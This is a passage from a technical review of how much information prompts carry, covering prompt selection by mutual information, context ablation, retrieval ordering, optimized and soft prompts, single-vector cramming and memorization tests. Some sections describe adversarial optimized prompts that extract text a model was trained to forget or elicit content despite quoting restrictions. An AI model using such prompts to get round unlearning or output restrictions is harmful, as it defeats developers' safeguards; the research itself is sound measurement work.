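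Most of the rules resemble one part of the mutual information formula. Global entropy resembles H(Y), but it counts only the model's top answer for each input and ignores how confident the model is. A rule based on minimum description length resembles H(Y | X). For each input, it chooses the prompt under which the model's answer has the lowest entropy and so the shortest expected code. Local entropy selects prompts with a high H(Y | X), even though a high value lowers mutual information, and on average it did no better than a randomly chosen prompt.

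No rule was best on every dataset. Global entropy had the highest average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight), at 0.597. Always choosing the best prompt would have given 0.680, so global entropy reached 87.8% of the maximum. This figure isn't comparable with Sorensen and colleagues' 90%, which counts only the improvement over an average template. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 80%, an average template already reaches 75% of the maximum.

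Combining global entropy with choosing a separate prompt for each input raised the result to 95.0%. However, rules that choose a prompt for each input were unstable when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with random halves of the prompt collection.

Rules that reward a high H(Y) also favor prompts that spread the answers evenly, which is a mistake when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Suppose 10% of emails are spam. A prompt that identifies them perfectly and with full confidence scores only 0.47 bits, while one that confidently splits the emails in half by some irrelevant feature scores 1 bit. As expected, global entropy did poorly on the unbalanced datasets. Mutual information did best on them, but Yang and colleagues left out datasets so unbalanced that always giving the most common answer would do well.

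Yang and colleagues also tested whether calibration, which here means correcting for the model's bias toward certain answers, improves the choice of prompt. Two existing corrections, including the one by Holtzman and colleagues, made the results worse. Both estimate the bias from a few inputs without content, such as an empty string. Yang and colleagues instead divide each answer's probability by its average over all the real inputs under the same prompt.

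Suppose that with a certain prompt, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on positive reviews and 0.70 on negative ones, with equal numbers of each. Without correction, it calls every review positive, even though its probabilities separate the two kinds. The correction divides each answer's probability by its average over all the reviews, which is 0.825 for "positive" and 0.175 for "negative". For a negative review, the corrected scores are 0.70/0.825 = 0.85 for "positive" and 0.30/0.175 = 1.71 for "negative", so the model now calls it negative. It still calls the positive reviews positive, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

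With this correction applied to both the choice of prompt and the final answers, a version of mutual information that scores every token of an answer reached an F1 of 0.676, or 96.8% of the best prompt's F1 with the same correction. Correcting only the choice of prompt made the results worse. A good prompt may therefore help partly by removing a bias that simple arithmetic can also remove.

### Do familiar prompts work better?

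Gonen and colleagues instead measured the perplexity of the prompt itself. They expected prompts that resemble the training text to work better, and took low perplexity as a sign of resemblance. Their measure depends on how probable the prompt is under the model, not on how much the prompt raises the probability of an answer.

They wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded them to about 100 or more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and then translating the results into other languages and back. For each prompt, they averaged the perplexity of the prompt and input together over 1,000 examples. On the news articles, OPT 175B had a rank correlation of −0.81 between perplexity and accuracy, so the less surprising prompts tended to do better. On film reviews, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.20. In translating single words, low perplexity went with a higher probability of the right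 word in all nine languages they tested with OPT.

Some of the correlation between perplexity and results is due to formatting. In the translation task, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts, the correlations were weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38.

Using the three prompts with the lowest perplexity instead of the handwritten ones raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for OPT 175B and 2.3 for Bloom, a multilingual model of about the same size. The effect varied widely across datasets, with Bloom gaining 10 points on one news dataset and losing 12.5 on another. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, choosing by perplexity did no better on average than choosing at random. They suggest that their prompts varied more in format, since the input could appear anywhere in the prompt, while Gonen and colleagues always put it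 first in classification tasks.

In the classification tasks, the two models' lists of the ten least surprising prompts had 7.1 prompts in common on average, but their lists of the ten most accurate had only 3.1. Familiar wording may help a model recognize a task, but much of a prompt's success depends on the particular model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

### Shuffling and deleting the context

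Altering a prompt step by step can show which parts of it the model uses. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) did this with long Wikipedia passages in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* They measured how much 512 extra tokens of earlier text helped a model predict what followed, and how much of this help remained after they shuffled or deleted words in the extra text.

An ordinary model may do badly on shuffled text just because it has never seen any. O'Connor and Andreas therefore trained a new model of the GPT-2 type for each kind of alteration, as V-information requires. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

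(L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where each L is the average loss of a model trained with that version of the extra text. If the loss is 4.00 bits per token with the full text, 4.20 without it and 4.05 with a shuffled version, the shuffling has removed 25%. The table gives their results in percent, separately for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and the 256 after those.

| Alteration | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
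|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |
| Substitute earlier text from the same document | 55 | 69 |

Earlier text on the same topic was a poor replacement for the extra text, so the extra text does more than indicate the topic. Yet complete sentences were mostly unnecessary. Deleting everything but the nouns removed only 20% of the usable information for the first 256 tokens, and deleting everything but the nouns and verbs removed 13%. Small changes in word order removed little usable information on average, even though they can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man".

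These are shares of a small total, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.06 bits per token. Losing a single fact would barely change such an average. For the more distant tokens, deleting all words except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs even improved the predictions. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text kept the model from overfitting its training data.

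They also gave altered text to a model trained on normal text. Deleting words did much more damage to this model, even where a retrained model lost almost nothing. Experiments on prompts nearly always use a fixed model in this way. If a shortened prompt makes the answer less likely, the missing words may have held information, or the model may handle the unusual form badly.

### Choosing and ordering retrieved passages

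Many current systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages often contain the answer, so a model can do well just by reading them. In *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried to choose the best order for a fixed set of passages without knowing the answer. Their score is the pointwise mutual information between the passages and the question. The question's probability without the passages is the same for every order, so the method chooses the order that makes the question most likely.

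They tested models from the Llama, Mistral and MPT families on short factual questions with 10, 20 or 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually higher with the highest-scoring order of passages than with the lowest-scoring one. With 20 passages, the difference was 4.0 percentage points for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 for its chat version, which was less sensitive to order. One chat model did slightly better with the lowest-scoring order of 30 passages.

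On 500 questions, ordering the passages with the method raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points over a random order. Putting the passage with the answer first would have raised it by 4.9 to 19.1 points, so the method achieved between 19% and 38% of the possible improvement. On questions that require longer explanations, it gained less than one point.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the passages with pairs of random 32-digit strings, which the model can't have learned in training, and asked for the string paired with a given one. The score and the probability of the right answer still rose and fell together as the position of the relevant pair changed. The score can therefore indicate how well a model reads its context when prior knowledge plays no part. Its obvious weakness is that a passage that repeats the question without answering it would also make the question more likely.

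When the correct answer is available, researchers can measure how much the retrieved documents raise its probability. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the answer's log-probability after the retrieved documents with its average log-probability after random documents. An empty context would be a biased baseline because it also differs in length and in the position of the text. Random documents control for both, but a gain over them could still come either from copying the answer or from knowledge that the retrieved documents helped the model use.

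A system also has to decide when to search. *L-RAG* (2026) starts with a summary and fetches more text if the average entropy of the model's first predictions is high. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that entropy reflects both a lack of knowledge and real randomness, and that retrieval can't remove the randomness. Grouping sampled answers by meaning removes the uncertainty that comes only from wording, but it takes 5 to 10 times as much computation.

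When a model's token probabilities aren't available, *PromptNCE* (2026) asks the model to estimate the probabilities itself, then compares the resulting mutual information with values derived from human data.

### When the context contradicts the model

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far a context c changes a model's answers to a question q. Their persuasion score is

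Σ P(a | c, q) log₂ [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ]

summed over all answers a. It is the average number of bits that the context saves on the answers the model gives after reading it, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. A true statement that raises the right answer to 0.9 scores 0.53 bits, and so does a false one that raises the wrong answer to 0.9. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the same quantity as a signal of how useful a retrieved passage is, but it measures only influence.

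A context's influence on a model's answers can still reveal something about the model's prior knowledge. Du and colleagues average the persuasion score over many contexts to get a question's susceptibility, which is the mutual information between context and answer. They used 122 kinds of questions, such as what a country's official language is, and asked each kind with 50 real and 50 invented names. The invented names serve as a control, since the model can't have learned anything about them. With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, questions about real names were significantly less susceptible than those about invented names for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open, and for 61 when they required a yes or no.

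Resistance to a contradictory context is therefore evidence that the model learned something about the subject, though what it learned may be false. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference between real and invented names. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer often appeared close together in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

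Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, added a direction to the measure. Their score is how much closer the context moves the model's answer probabilities to a chosen target, calculated as the distance without the context minus the distance with it. In the simplest version, this is the change in the target's probability. With the right answer as the target, the true statement scores +0.4 and the false one −0.4. Other versions account for the fact that a rating of 8 is closer to 9 than a rating of 3 is.

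They used this to test Qwen 2.5 models on film ratings, with nine positive reviews and one negative review in the prompt. The negative review affected the models' probabilities more at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle, but the ratings that the models actually gave did not show this pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether better instructions bring a model closer to expert judgment. Qwen 2.5 7B rated sentences from British party manifestos on a scale from left to right, with or without detailed definitions of the terms. On average, the definitions moved the model's probabilities only slightly toward the experts' ratings, and for some sentences the probabilities moved further away. Five randomly chosen examples of expert ratings brought the model closer to the experts on social issues but further from them on economic ones.

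## Prompts found by optimization, and how much they carry themselves

Choosing among 100 handwritten templates can add only a few bits of information about the answers to a test. An optimizer can search a far larger set of prompts, including many that no person would write, and adjust a prompt to maximize the probability of the correct answers. Optimized prompts usually beat handwritten ones, but the search needs some correct answers to guide it, so the finished prompt may contain information that the model never had.

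### Searching over words and over vectors

Many early experiments used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, so the cross-entropy of a one-word answer depends on a single probability. To optimize a prompt for a relation such as place of birth, researchers collect N pairs of a subject and its correct answer. They put every subject into the same prompt t and look for the t that minimizes

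−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(answer | subject, t)

The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

A model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The gradient gives the effect that a small change in each number would have on the cross-entropy. An optimizer can shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy, compute the gradient again, and repeat. The final vectors usually match no word in the vocabulary, so the result is called a soft prompt.

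Qin and Eisner (*Learning How to Ask*, 2021) explain the appeal of soft prompts with the phrase "performed until his death in", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. A soft version can weaken "performed" and "his" without removing them. Qin and Eisner also trained several soft prompts for each relation and took a weighted average of their predictions, learning the weights along with the prompts.

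Searching over real words is harder because an optimizer can't shift a word slightly. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, describe AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that starts with placeholder tokens and replaces them one at a time. The gradient g provides a quick estimate of how much a replacement would change the cross-entropy:

(v_new − v_old) · g

where v_old and v_new are the vectors of the old and new tokens. The program reruns the model with the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. The results are made of real words but rarely of sentences. For a person's country of citizenship, AutoPrompt's prompt included the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Both kinds of search need the model's gradients, so outsiders can't run them on a model that returns only text.

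### Did earlier tests underestimate BERT?

In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a benchmark of facts with one-word answers. Its most widely used part has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. The team wrote one prompt per relation by hand, such as "Dante was born in ____." They treated BERT's accuracy as a lower bound on the facts it had stored, because a better prompt might retrieve more.

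With the handwritten prompts, the smaller BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Prompts that other researchers had paraphrased or found in existing text reached 34.1%, and AutoPrompt reached 43.3%. Qin and Eisner's best soft prompts reached 50.7%. The starting point hardly mattered, since prompts that began as random vectors rose from 0.7% to 48.1%. Qin and Eisner concluded that "language models know more than we realized".

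This conclusion is less safe than it looked, because Zhong and colleagues showed that the training pairs can reveal many test answers even though none of those pairs appear in the test. One would not expect Dante's birthplace to help a prompt predict John Donne's. They had developed a similar soft-prompt method, OptiPrompt, which was right for 48.6% of the same facts. Before crediting BERT with the improvement, they tried to predict the test facts from the training pairs without a language model.

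Always giving a relation's most common answer was right 17.3% of the time on average. Some relations have a dominant answer. French is correct for 60% of the questions about people's native languages, and Antarctica for 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on. A simple statistical classifier that also used the words in the subject's name was right 24.6% of the time. It was right 62% of the time for manufacturers, because a product's name can contain its manufacturer's name, as in Chevrolet Impala.

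A prompt needs very little information to exploit such a pattern. Suppose a test asks for the native languages of 1,000 people, 600 of whom are French speakers, and the model at first gives "French" a probability of 1/64 for everyone. A prompt that raises this to 0.6 for everyone saves about 5.3 bits on each French speaker, or about 3,200 bits in total. Specifying one word in BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 takes less than 15 bits. The saving can exceed the number of bits needed to specify the prompt because that bound applies only to an averaged baseline. Compared with a neutral prompt, a 15-bit hint can raise accuracy to 60% without giving the model information about any particular person.

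To test whether optimized prompts do this, Zhong and colleagues optimized them for a copy of BERT with random parameters. This network had not been trained on any text, so any correct answers had to come from the training pairs used to optimize the prompts. AutoPrompt got none of the facts right, but OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers. Most of these answers, but not all, were the most common one for the relation. When only the word vectors were random, both methods found prompts that produced correct answers.

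AutoPrompt's failure on the fully random network doesn't rule out that its prompts carry information themselves too, because that network is also harder to optimize for. With AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations, the real BERT gave the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the position a person held contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

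Zhong and colleagues then divided the test into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models could predict it after training on the same pairs. The models were the statistical classifier, a BERT with all its parameters randomized, and a BERT with only its word vectors randomized. There were 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows the smaller BERT's accuracy in percent.

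| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Paraphrased or mined from text | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 points on the hard ones. OptiPrompt beat them by 34.1 and 8.7 points. The easy facts are less than a third of the test, but they account for roughly two-thirds of OptiPrompt's improvement.

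The division between easy and hard facts is imperfect. The handwritten prompts used no training pairs and still got 41.5% of the easy facts right, so BERT either knew some of them or could guess them from the names. Zhong and colleagues also note that a hard fact may follow from a pattern that their three models missed. Individual answers are mixed. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly answered that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, whereas the handwritten prompt had produced London, but it also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

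Countries and their capitals provide a useful check because almost every answer is different. Always giving the most common answer would be right only 0.2% of the time, so the training pairs contain almost no information about the test answers. Handwritten prompts did best on these facts, with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that only a few prompts work well for this relation and that the optimizer has trouble finding them.

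Qin and Eisner had also run a stricter test, in which no answer appeared in both the training and test pairs. Compared with prompts mined from text, soft prompts raised accuracy from 18.9% to 23.0% for the smaller BERT and from 23.8% to 27.0% for the larger one. On the ordinary split, the gains were 12 to 17 points. The stricter test may be slightly unfair to soft prompts, because a prompt that has learned to favor common training answers now loses points for it. Even so, both teams' controls support the conclusion that handwritten prompts miss some of what BERT can predict, but that most of the improvement from optimization isn't evidence of knowledge that earlier tests overlooked.

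In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) still considered it unclear whether the gains from optimized prompts came from new information leaking into the model. They describe two ways to reduce the problem. One is to use a test in which all answers are equally common. The other is to train the prompt so that every candidate answer is equally probable when the subject is missing, and the right one becomes more probable when the subject is present. This training removes the reward for favoring one answer regardless of the subject. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the original goal of extracting knowledge with optimized prompts somewhat obsolete, since newer models respond well to ordinary language. However, what the prompt itself contributes is still relevant whenever someone optimizes one.

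### How much a single vector can hold

A soft prompt for factual questions has to work for hundreds of subjects. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much a vector can hold when it has to work for only one text. They placed a separate trainable vector in front of each text, kept the model fixed, and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to minimize the text's cross-entropy. They counted a text as reproduced if the model's most probable token was correct at more than 99% of positions under teacher forcing.

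The experiments used three kinds of text. The first was old books from Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training. The second was fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data. The third was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Bits saved are the reduction in the text's cross-entropy from adding the vector.

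| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Additional tokens predicted correctly | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The average numbers of bits the vector saved on the old books, the fan fiction and the random words are within 7% of each other. They differ by less than the typical variation among texts of the same kind, which was between about 550 and 760 bits. If the vector worked mainly by retrieving text the model had seen in training, it should save far more bits on the old books than on the fan fiction, and very few on random words. The model can't have learned the random sequences in training, so the information about them must be in the vector. The simplest explanation for the similar savings on the other texts is that the vector supplied those bits too.

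The length of the reproduced text depends on both the vector and the model's knowledge of language. Llama can partly predict ordinary prose, so the vector only has to provide what Llama would get wrong, and the same number of bits covers about twice as many tokens. The number of bits saved, however, mostly reflects the vector's capacity.

Kuratov and colleagues found the same limit when they varied the length of the texts. A model could reproduce a text if the text's cross-entropy without the vector was below a certain value, which differed from model to model. For longer texts, the vector lowered the cross-entropy by only about that value. With a limit of 4,900 bits, for example, the vector can lower a text's cross-entropy from 3,000 bits to almost zero, or from 8,000 bits to about 3,100. The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B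 reproduced 7,168 tokens.

The limit is far below what the vector could hold in principle. Llama-3.1-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Kuratov and colleagues stored each number in 16 bits, so one vector takes 65,536 bits. The measured saving is about 7% of that. If every possible vector is treated as equally likely, encoding the prompt also takes 65,536 bits. The ratio of 1,568 tokens to one vector therefore overstates the compression. Kuratov and colleagues point out that the vector takes more disk space than the plain text it reproduces, while arithmetic coding with a small language model shrinks the same kind of text almost sevenfold.

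One reason for the unused capacity may be that many different vectors produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized vectors for the same text from different random starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Much of the raw capacity therefore goes to differences between vectors that don't change the output.

The limit also depends on the model. Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-1B and Llama-3.2-1B all use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but their savings on the old books were 793, 1,901 and 2,120 bits. So the experiment measures how much information a particular model can take in from one vector. The Pythia models' savings also varied more across the three kinds of text. Pythia-1.4B saved 1,108 bits on random words, more than on the books, although its familiarity with the books would predict the opposite.

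The models probably trained on the old books, but a model rarely memorizes a passage from an ordinary book that appeared only once or twice in its training data. A passage that the model can already complete from the first few words should take up much less of a vector's capacity, so short optimized prompts can also test for memorization. Kuratov and colleagues found that typical passages from the training data get no such advantage.

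### High scores and failed recitations

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy only under teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had the model continue from its own output instead. They first repeated the original procedure and stopped when about 99% of the tokens were right. For Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding then reproduced only 0.4% of the text.

Nearly all the vectors failed at the very start. The remaining errors were concentrated at the first two positions, where the model has almost nothing except the vector to predict from. Under teacher forcing, a wrong first token is one mistake among 1,568 tokens, because the program supplies the right token before the next prediction. Under greedy decoding, the model continues from the wrong token and never returns to the correct text. The cross-entropy reduction can be thousands of bits in both cases.

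Their alternative, progressive cramming, begins with a vector for the first token of the text. Once the model predicts that token correctly, the program adds the second and adjusts the vector until both are right. It continues this way until it can't add another token within its step budget. On average, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens with every prediction correct under teacher forcing. Greedy decoding accuracy still depended heavily on how they had trained the vector. The table gives this accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

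| Training of the vector | Teacher forcing | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,568 tokens at once, stopped at about 99% | 99.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,568 tokens at once, in a comparison of model sizes | 99.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,568 tokens at once, in the main comparison | 99.96 | 40.4 |
| One token at a time | 100 | 68.5 |
| One token at a time, with a safety margin | 100 | 97.1 |

The average was 40.4%, but the standard deviation was 48.6 points, so some texts must have been reproduced almost completely and others hardly at all.

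Vectors with perfect scores under teacher forcing were only 68.5% accurate in ordinary decoding. The paper's main comparison gives them 100% under greedy decoding, which assumes that the two procedures do exactly the same arithmetic. Teacher forcing processes the whole text in one pass, while greedy decoding works on a text that grows by one token at a time, and the software adds up the numbers in a different order. The rounding errors are tiny, but training stopped as soon as the right token was barely ahead of the next most likely one, so a tiny error could reverse their order.

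The safety margin in the last row required the right token to be at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the competing token. This reduced capacity somewhat, and the average length fell to 1,251 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to leave the training unchanged and make the two calculations match.

Other experiments in the paper support the idea that the vector supplies what the model can't predict. The more bits a token took without the vector, the more steps the optimizer needed to add it. The rank correlation was 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correlation was positive in all 50 texts. With the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B, letting the model read 1,024 tokens of the preceding text hardly changed the number of new tokens that one vector could hold (360, compared with 335 without it).

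The number of bits saved can also mislead, as a control with untrained layers shows. Tarasov and colleagues randomized all of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers, the successive stages of its computation, and kept only its learned word vectors and output stage. The number of tokens that one vector could hold dropped from 335 to 148, but the bits saved rose from 1,208 to 4,396. That is about 30 bits per token, almost twice what guessing evenly across the vocabulary would require. Without the vector, the randomized network must have given the correct tokens far lower probability than even guessing would, which means that much of the saving comes from a poor baseline. Bits saved track a vector's capacity only when the model predicts reasonably well without the vector.

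Vectors that make a model reproduce a text perfectly can also damage its other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the opening part of HellaSwag questions, then put each vector in front of the original text, which the model could still read in full. Llama's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, counting only the vectors that had reproduced their text perfectly. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. Guessing would give 25% on both.

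The effect was even larger when the models had to write their answers. On a sample of MMLU exam questions with five worked examples each, Llama normally answered 63.2% correctly. A vector trained on the worked examples reduced this to 48.1%, and one trained on both the examples and the question reduced it to zero, with no readable answers. A random vector in the same place left accuracy at 62.7%, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain these drops. The drop to zero may come partly from the training goal, since the optimizer had adjusted the vector to make Llama recite the prompt rather than answer it.

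To find where the damage happens, Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's access to the vector in selected layers. In a transformer, each position gathers information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The vector received 20% to 60% of all attention in some layers, but almost nothing changed when they blocked access in any one of the late layers where it received the most. Blocking access in the first several of Llama's 32 layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but it also destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. The model thus takes in the text's information in the same early layers where the vector disrupts its normal reading. Two other models showed the same pattern.

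These vectors make a model recite a passage without enabling it to answer questions about the passage, whereas a person who has read it can usually do both. So a large cross-entropy reduction on a text isn't evidence that the model can use what the text says.

### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Prompts made of real tokens can hold far less information than free vectors. Specifying twenty tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes at most 340 bits, while a single vector can convey nearly 4,900 bits to Llama-3.1-8B. A short prompt that makes a long and specific text probable must therefore rely more on the model. It is still hard to work out what such a prompt means, because the optimization does not favor sensible language.

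Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that many ordinary prompts have equivalents that people can't understand but that make a model behave similarly. They found these "evil twins" by maximum likelihood, searching for the prompt that makes a given set of outputs most probable, which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy of the outputs. The twins also worked on models other than the one used in the search.

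Such transfer shows that a prompt doesn't depend entirely on one model's peculiarities, but it doesn't show whether the information comes from the prompt or the model. Two models that have learned the same fact might respond to the same cue, but a prompt that gives away the most common answer would also work on any model that can read it.

Some of the strings contain recognizable clues to the target text. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), optimized gibberish included the token "wiki" when the target was text from Wikipedia and "title" when it was a news headline. For some models, gibberish made the target text more probable than ordinary prompts did. Longer and less predictable targets were harder to elicit. Content that researchers had trained a model to forget was also harder, which suggests that these prompts draw on what the model has stored. If so, they differ from Kuratov and colleagues'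 vectors, which worked about equally well for texts the model had never seen.

*Evil twins are not that evil* describes earlier work in which optimized prompts and comparable natural text often took different paths through a model's layers. Shuffling the tokens harmed optimized prompts more than natural ones in some model families and less in others. So even if an unreadable prompt and a plain question produce the same answer, the question's wording may not explain how the unreadable prompt works.

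Soft prompts are even harder to interpret. Qin and Eisner trained vectors to make BERT name the instrument a musician plays, then looked up the nearest real words. Many of the words had to do with music, but they formed no meaningful phrases, and it wasn't obvious why they would have that effect. AutoPrompt's "consecrated" does look like a hint at "bishop", but mainly to someone who already knows that BERT answered "bishop" every time.

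Testing how an optimized prompt works is easier than inferring it from the prompt's words. For example, if "wiki" seems to cause a drop in cross-entropy, a researcher can delete it from the gibberish prompt, or add it to a neutral one, and score the same target text again.

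## Memorized text: short prompts and matched controls

For most facts, nobody can check whether the model learned them in training or the prompt revealed them. Memorized text is easier to check because some developers publish their training data, and no model can have memorized a passage written after its training ended. If cross-entropy detects what a model learned from its training text, it should distinguish passages in that text from similar passages outside it.

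*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorization as assigning unusually high probability to specific sequences from the training data. Deciding what counts as unusual is hard because a good model also assigns high probability to clichés and number sequences it never saw in that exact form.

### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

The most common test gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that a developer can defeat this test with a small change, such as an instruction not to quote. Allowing any prompt has the opposite problem, because the prompt could contain the whole passage and a request to repeat it. They therefore allow any prompt but take its length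 into account. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

ACR = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it

A prompt elicits the target if greedy decoding from that prompt reproduces the target exactly. If a four-token prompt elicits a twelve-token line from *Hamlet*, the ratio of target length to prompt length is 3. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized when this ratio is above 1. They reason that if a prompt is shorter than the text it produces, the rest of the text must be stored in the model's parameters.

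They count tokens instead of bits partly so that courts and other non-specialists can follow the argument. They also point out that rescaling a model's probabilities can change the cross-entropy of a text without changing any greedy answer.

The search starts with five random tokens and improves them with a gradient method similar to AutoPrompt's. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer. If it finds none within a set number of steps, it adds five tokens. The search can miss shorter prompts, so the ratio it finds is a lower limit on the true one.

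For Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is public, 47 of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, and the average ratio was 1.17. Larger Pythia models memorized more of the quotations. Random Wikipedia sentences from the training data had a lower average ratio, and those with a ratio above 1 were mostly stock sentences that appear many times online.

The short prompts also brought out text that models no longer gave in answer to ordinary questions. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this training, the model couldn't complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts still elicited a considerable share of them. The results were similar for a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The right answers to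 questions about the books had become less probable but were still more probable than wrong ones.

### A quotation from after the training cutoff

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran two main controls on Pythia models, using 100 random token strings and sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. They found no prompt shorter than its target in either control.

The result for the random strings was almost guaranteed, whatever the model had learned. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation for each prompt, and there are far more strings of a given length than shorter prompts. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. The news sentences are a real test, but they differ from famous quotations in style.

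For a closer control, described in the paper's appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations. The average ratio fell to 0.68, which they take as evidence that the measure responds to exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1, even though Pythia had presumably never seen most of the paraphrases. Some of that 11% may be so close to the originals that the model's memory of the originals helped, and the rest would be false positives.

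In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which has 17 tokens, they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. For a 23-token statement about worst-case scenarios by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, they found a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05. Brunson's statement passes the test even though the model can't have memorized it, since he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2's training.

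Token counts don't show how much information the Brunson prompt can hold. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, the prompt's 22 tokens can hold about 330 bits, while the statement would take only about 90 if the model needs four bits per token for ordinary English. The prompt also reuses several of the statement's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, which could bring the ratio below 1. The Gretzky prompt reuses no words from its target.

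Cooper and colleagues changed the original test's criterion for accepting a prompt. The published program checks prompts by teacher forcing, and in 11 of their 16 runs it accepted a prompt that failed under greedy decoding. They instead accepted a prompt if the target's tokens had an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees a probability of only about 9% for the whole statement. We also can't estimate from a single counterexample how often the method goes wrong. The counterexample does show that a ratio above 1 is not enough to establish memorization, though Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line.

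### How matched texts set the threshold

Cooper and colleagues propose measuring how high unseen texts score and requiring a higher score as evidence of memorization. They first fix the procedure, including the model, the way of choosing prompts and the score. The prompt is usually the 50 tokens before the target in the original document, and the score is the probability of the exact target after that prompt, computed by teacher forcing. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues introduced this kind of score in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2025) because the greedy test gives only a yes or no for a single query.

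The next step is to collect N control passages that the model can't have seen but that otherwise resemble the passages under test in source, format and length. The researcher scores them in the same way and chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of calling an unseen passage memorized. Each passage s under test then gets a p-value:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

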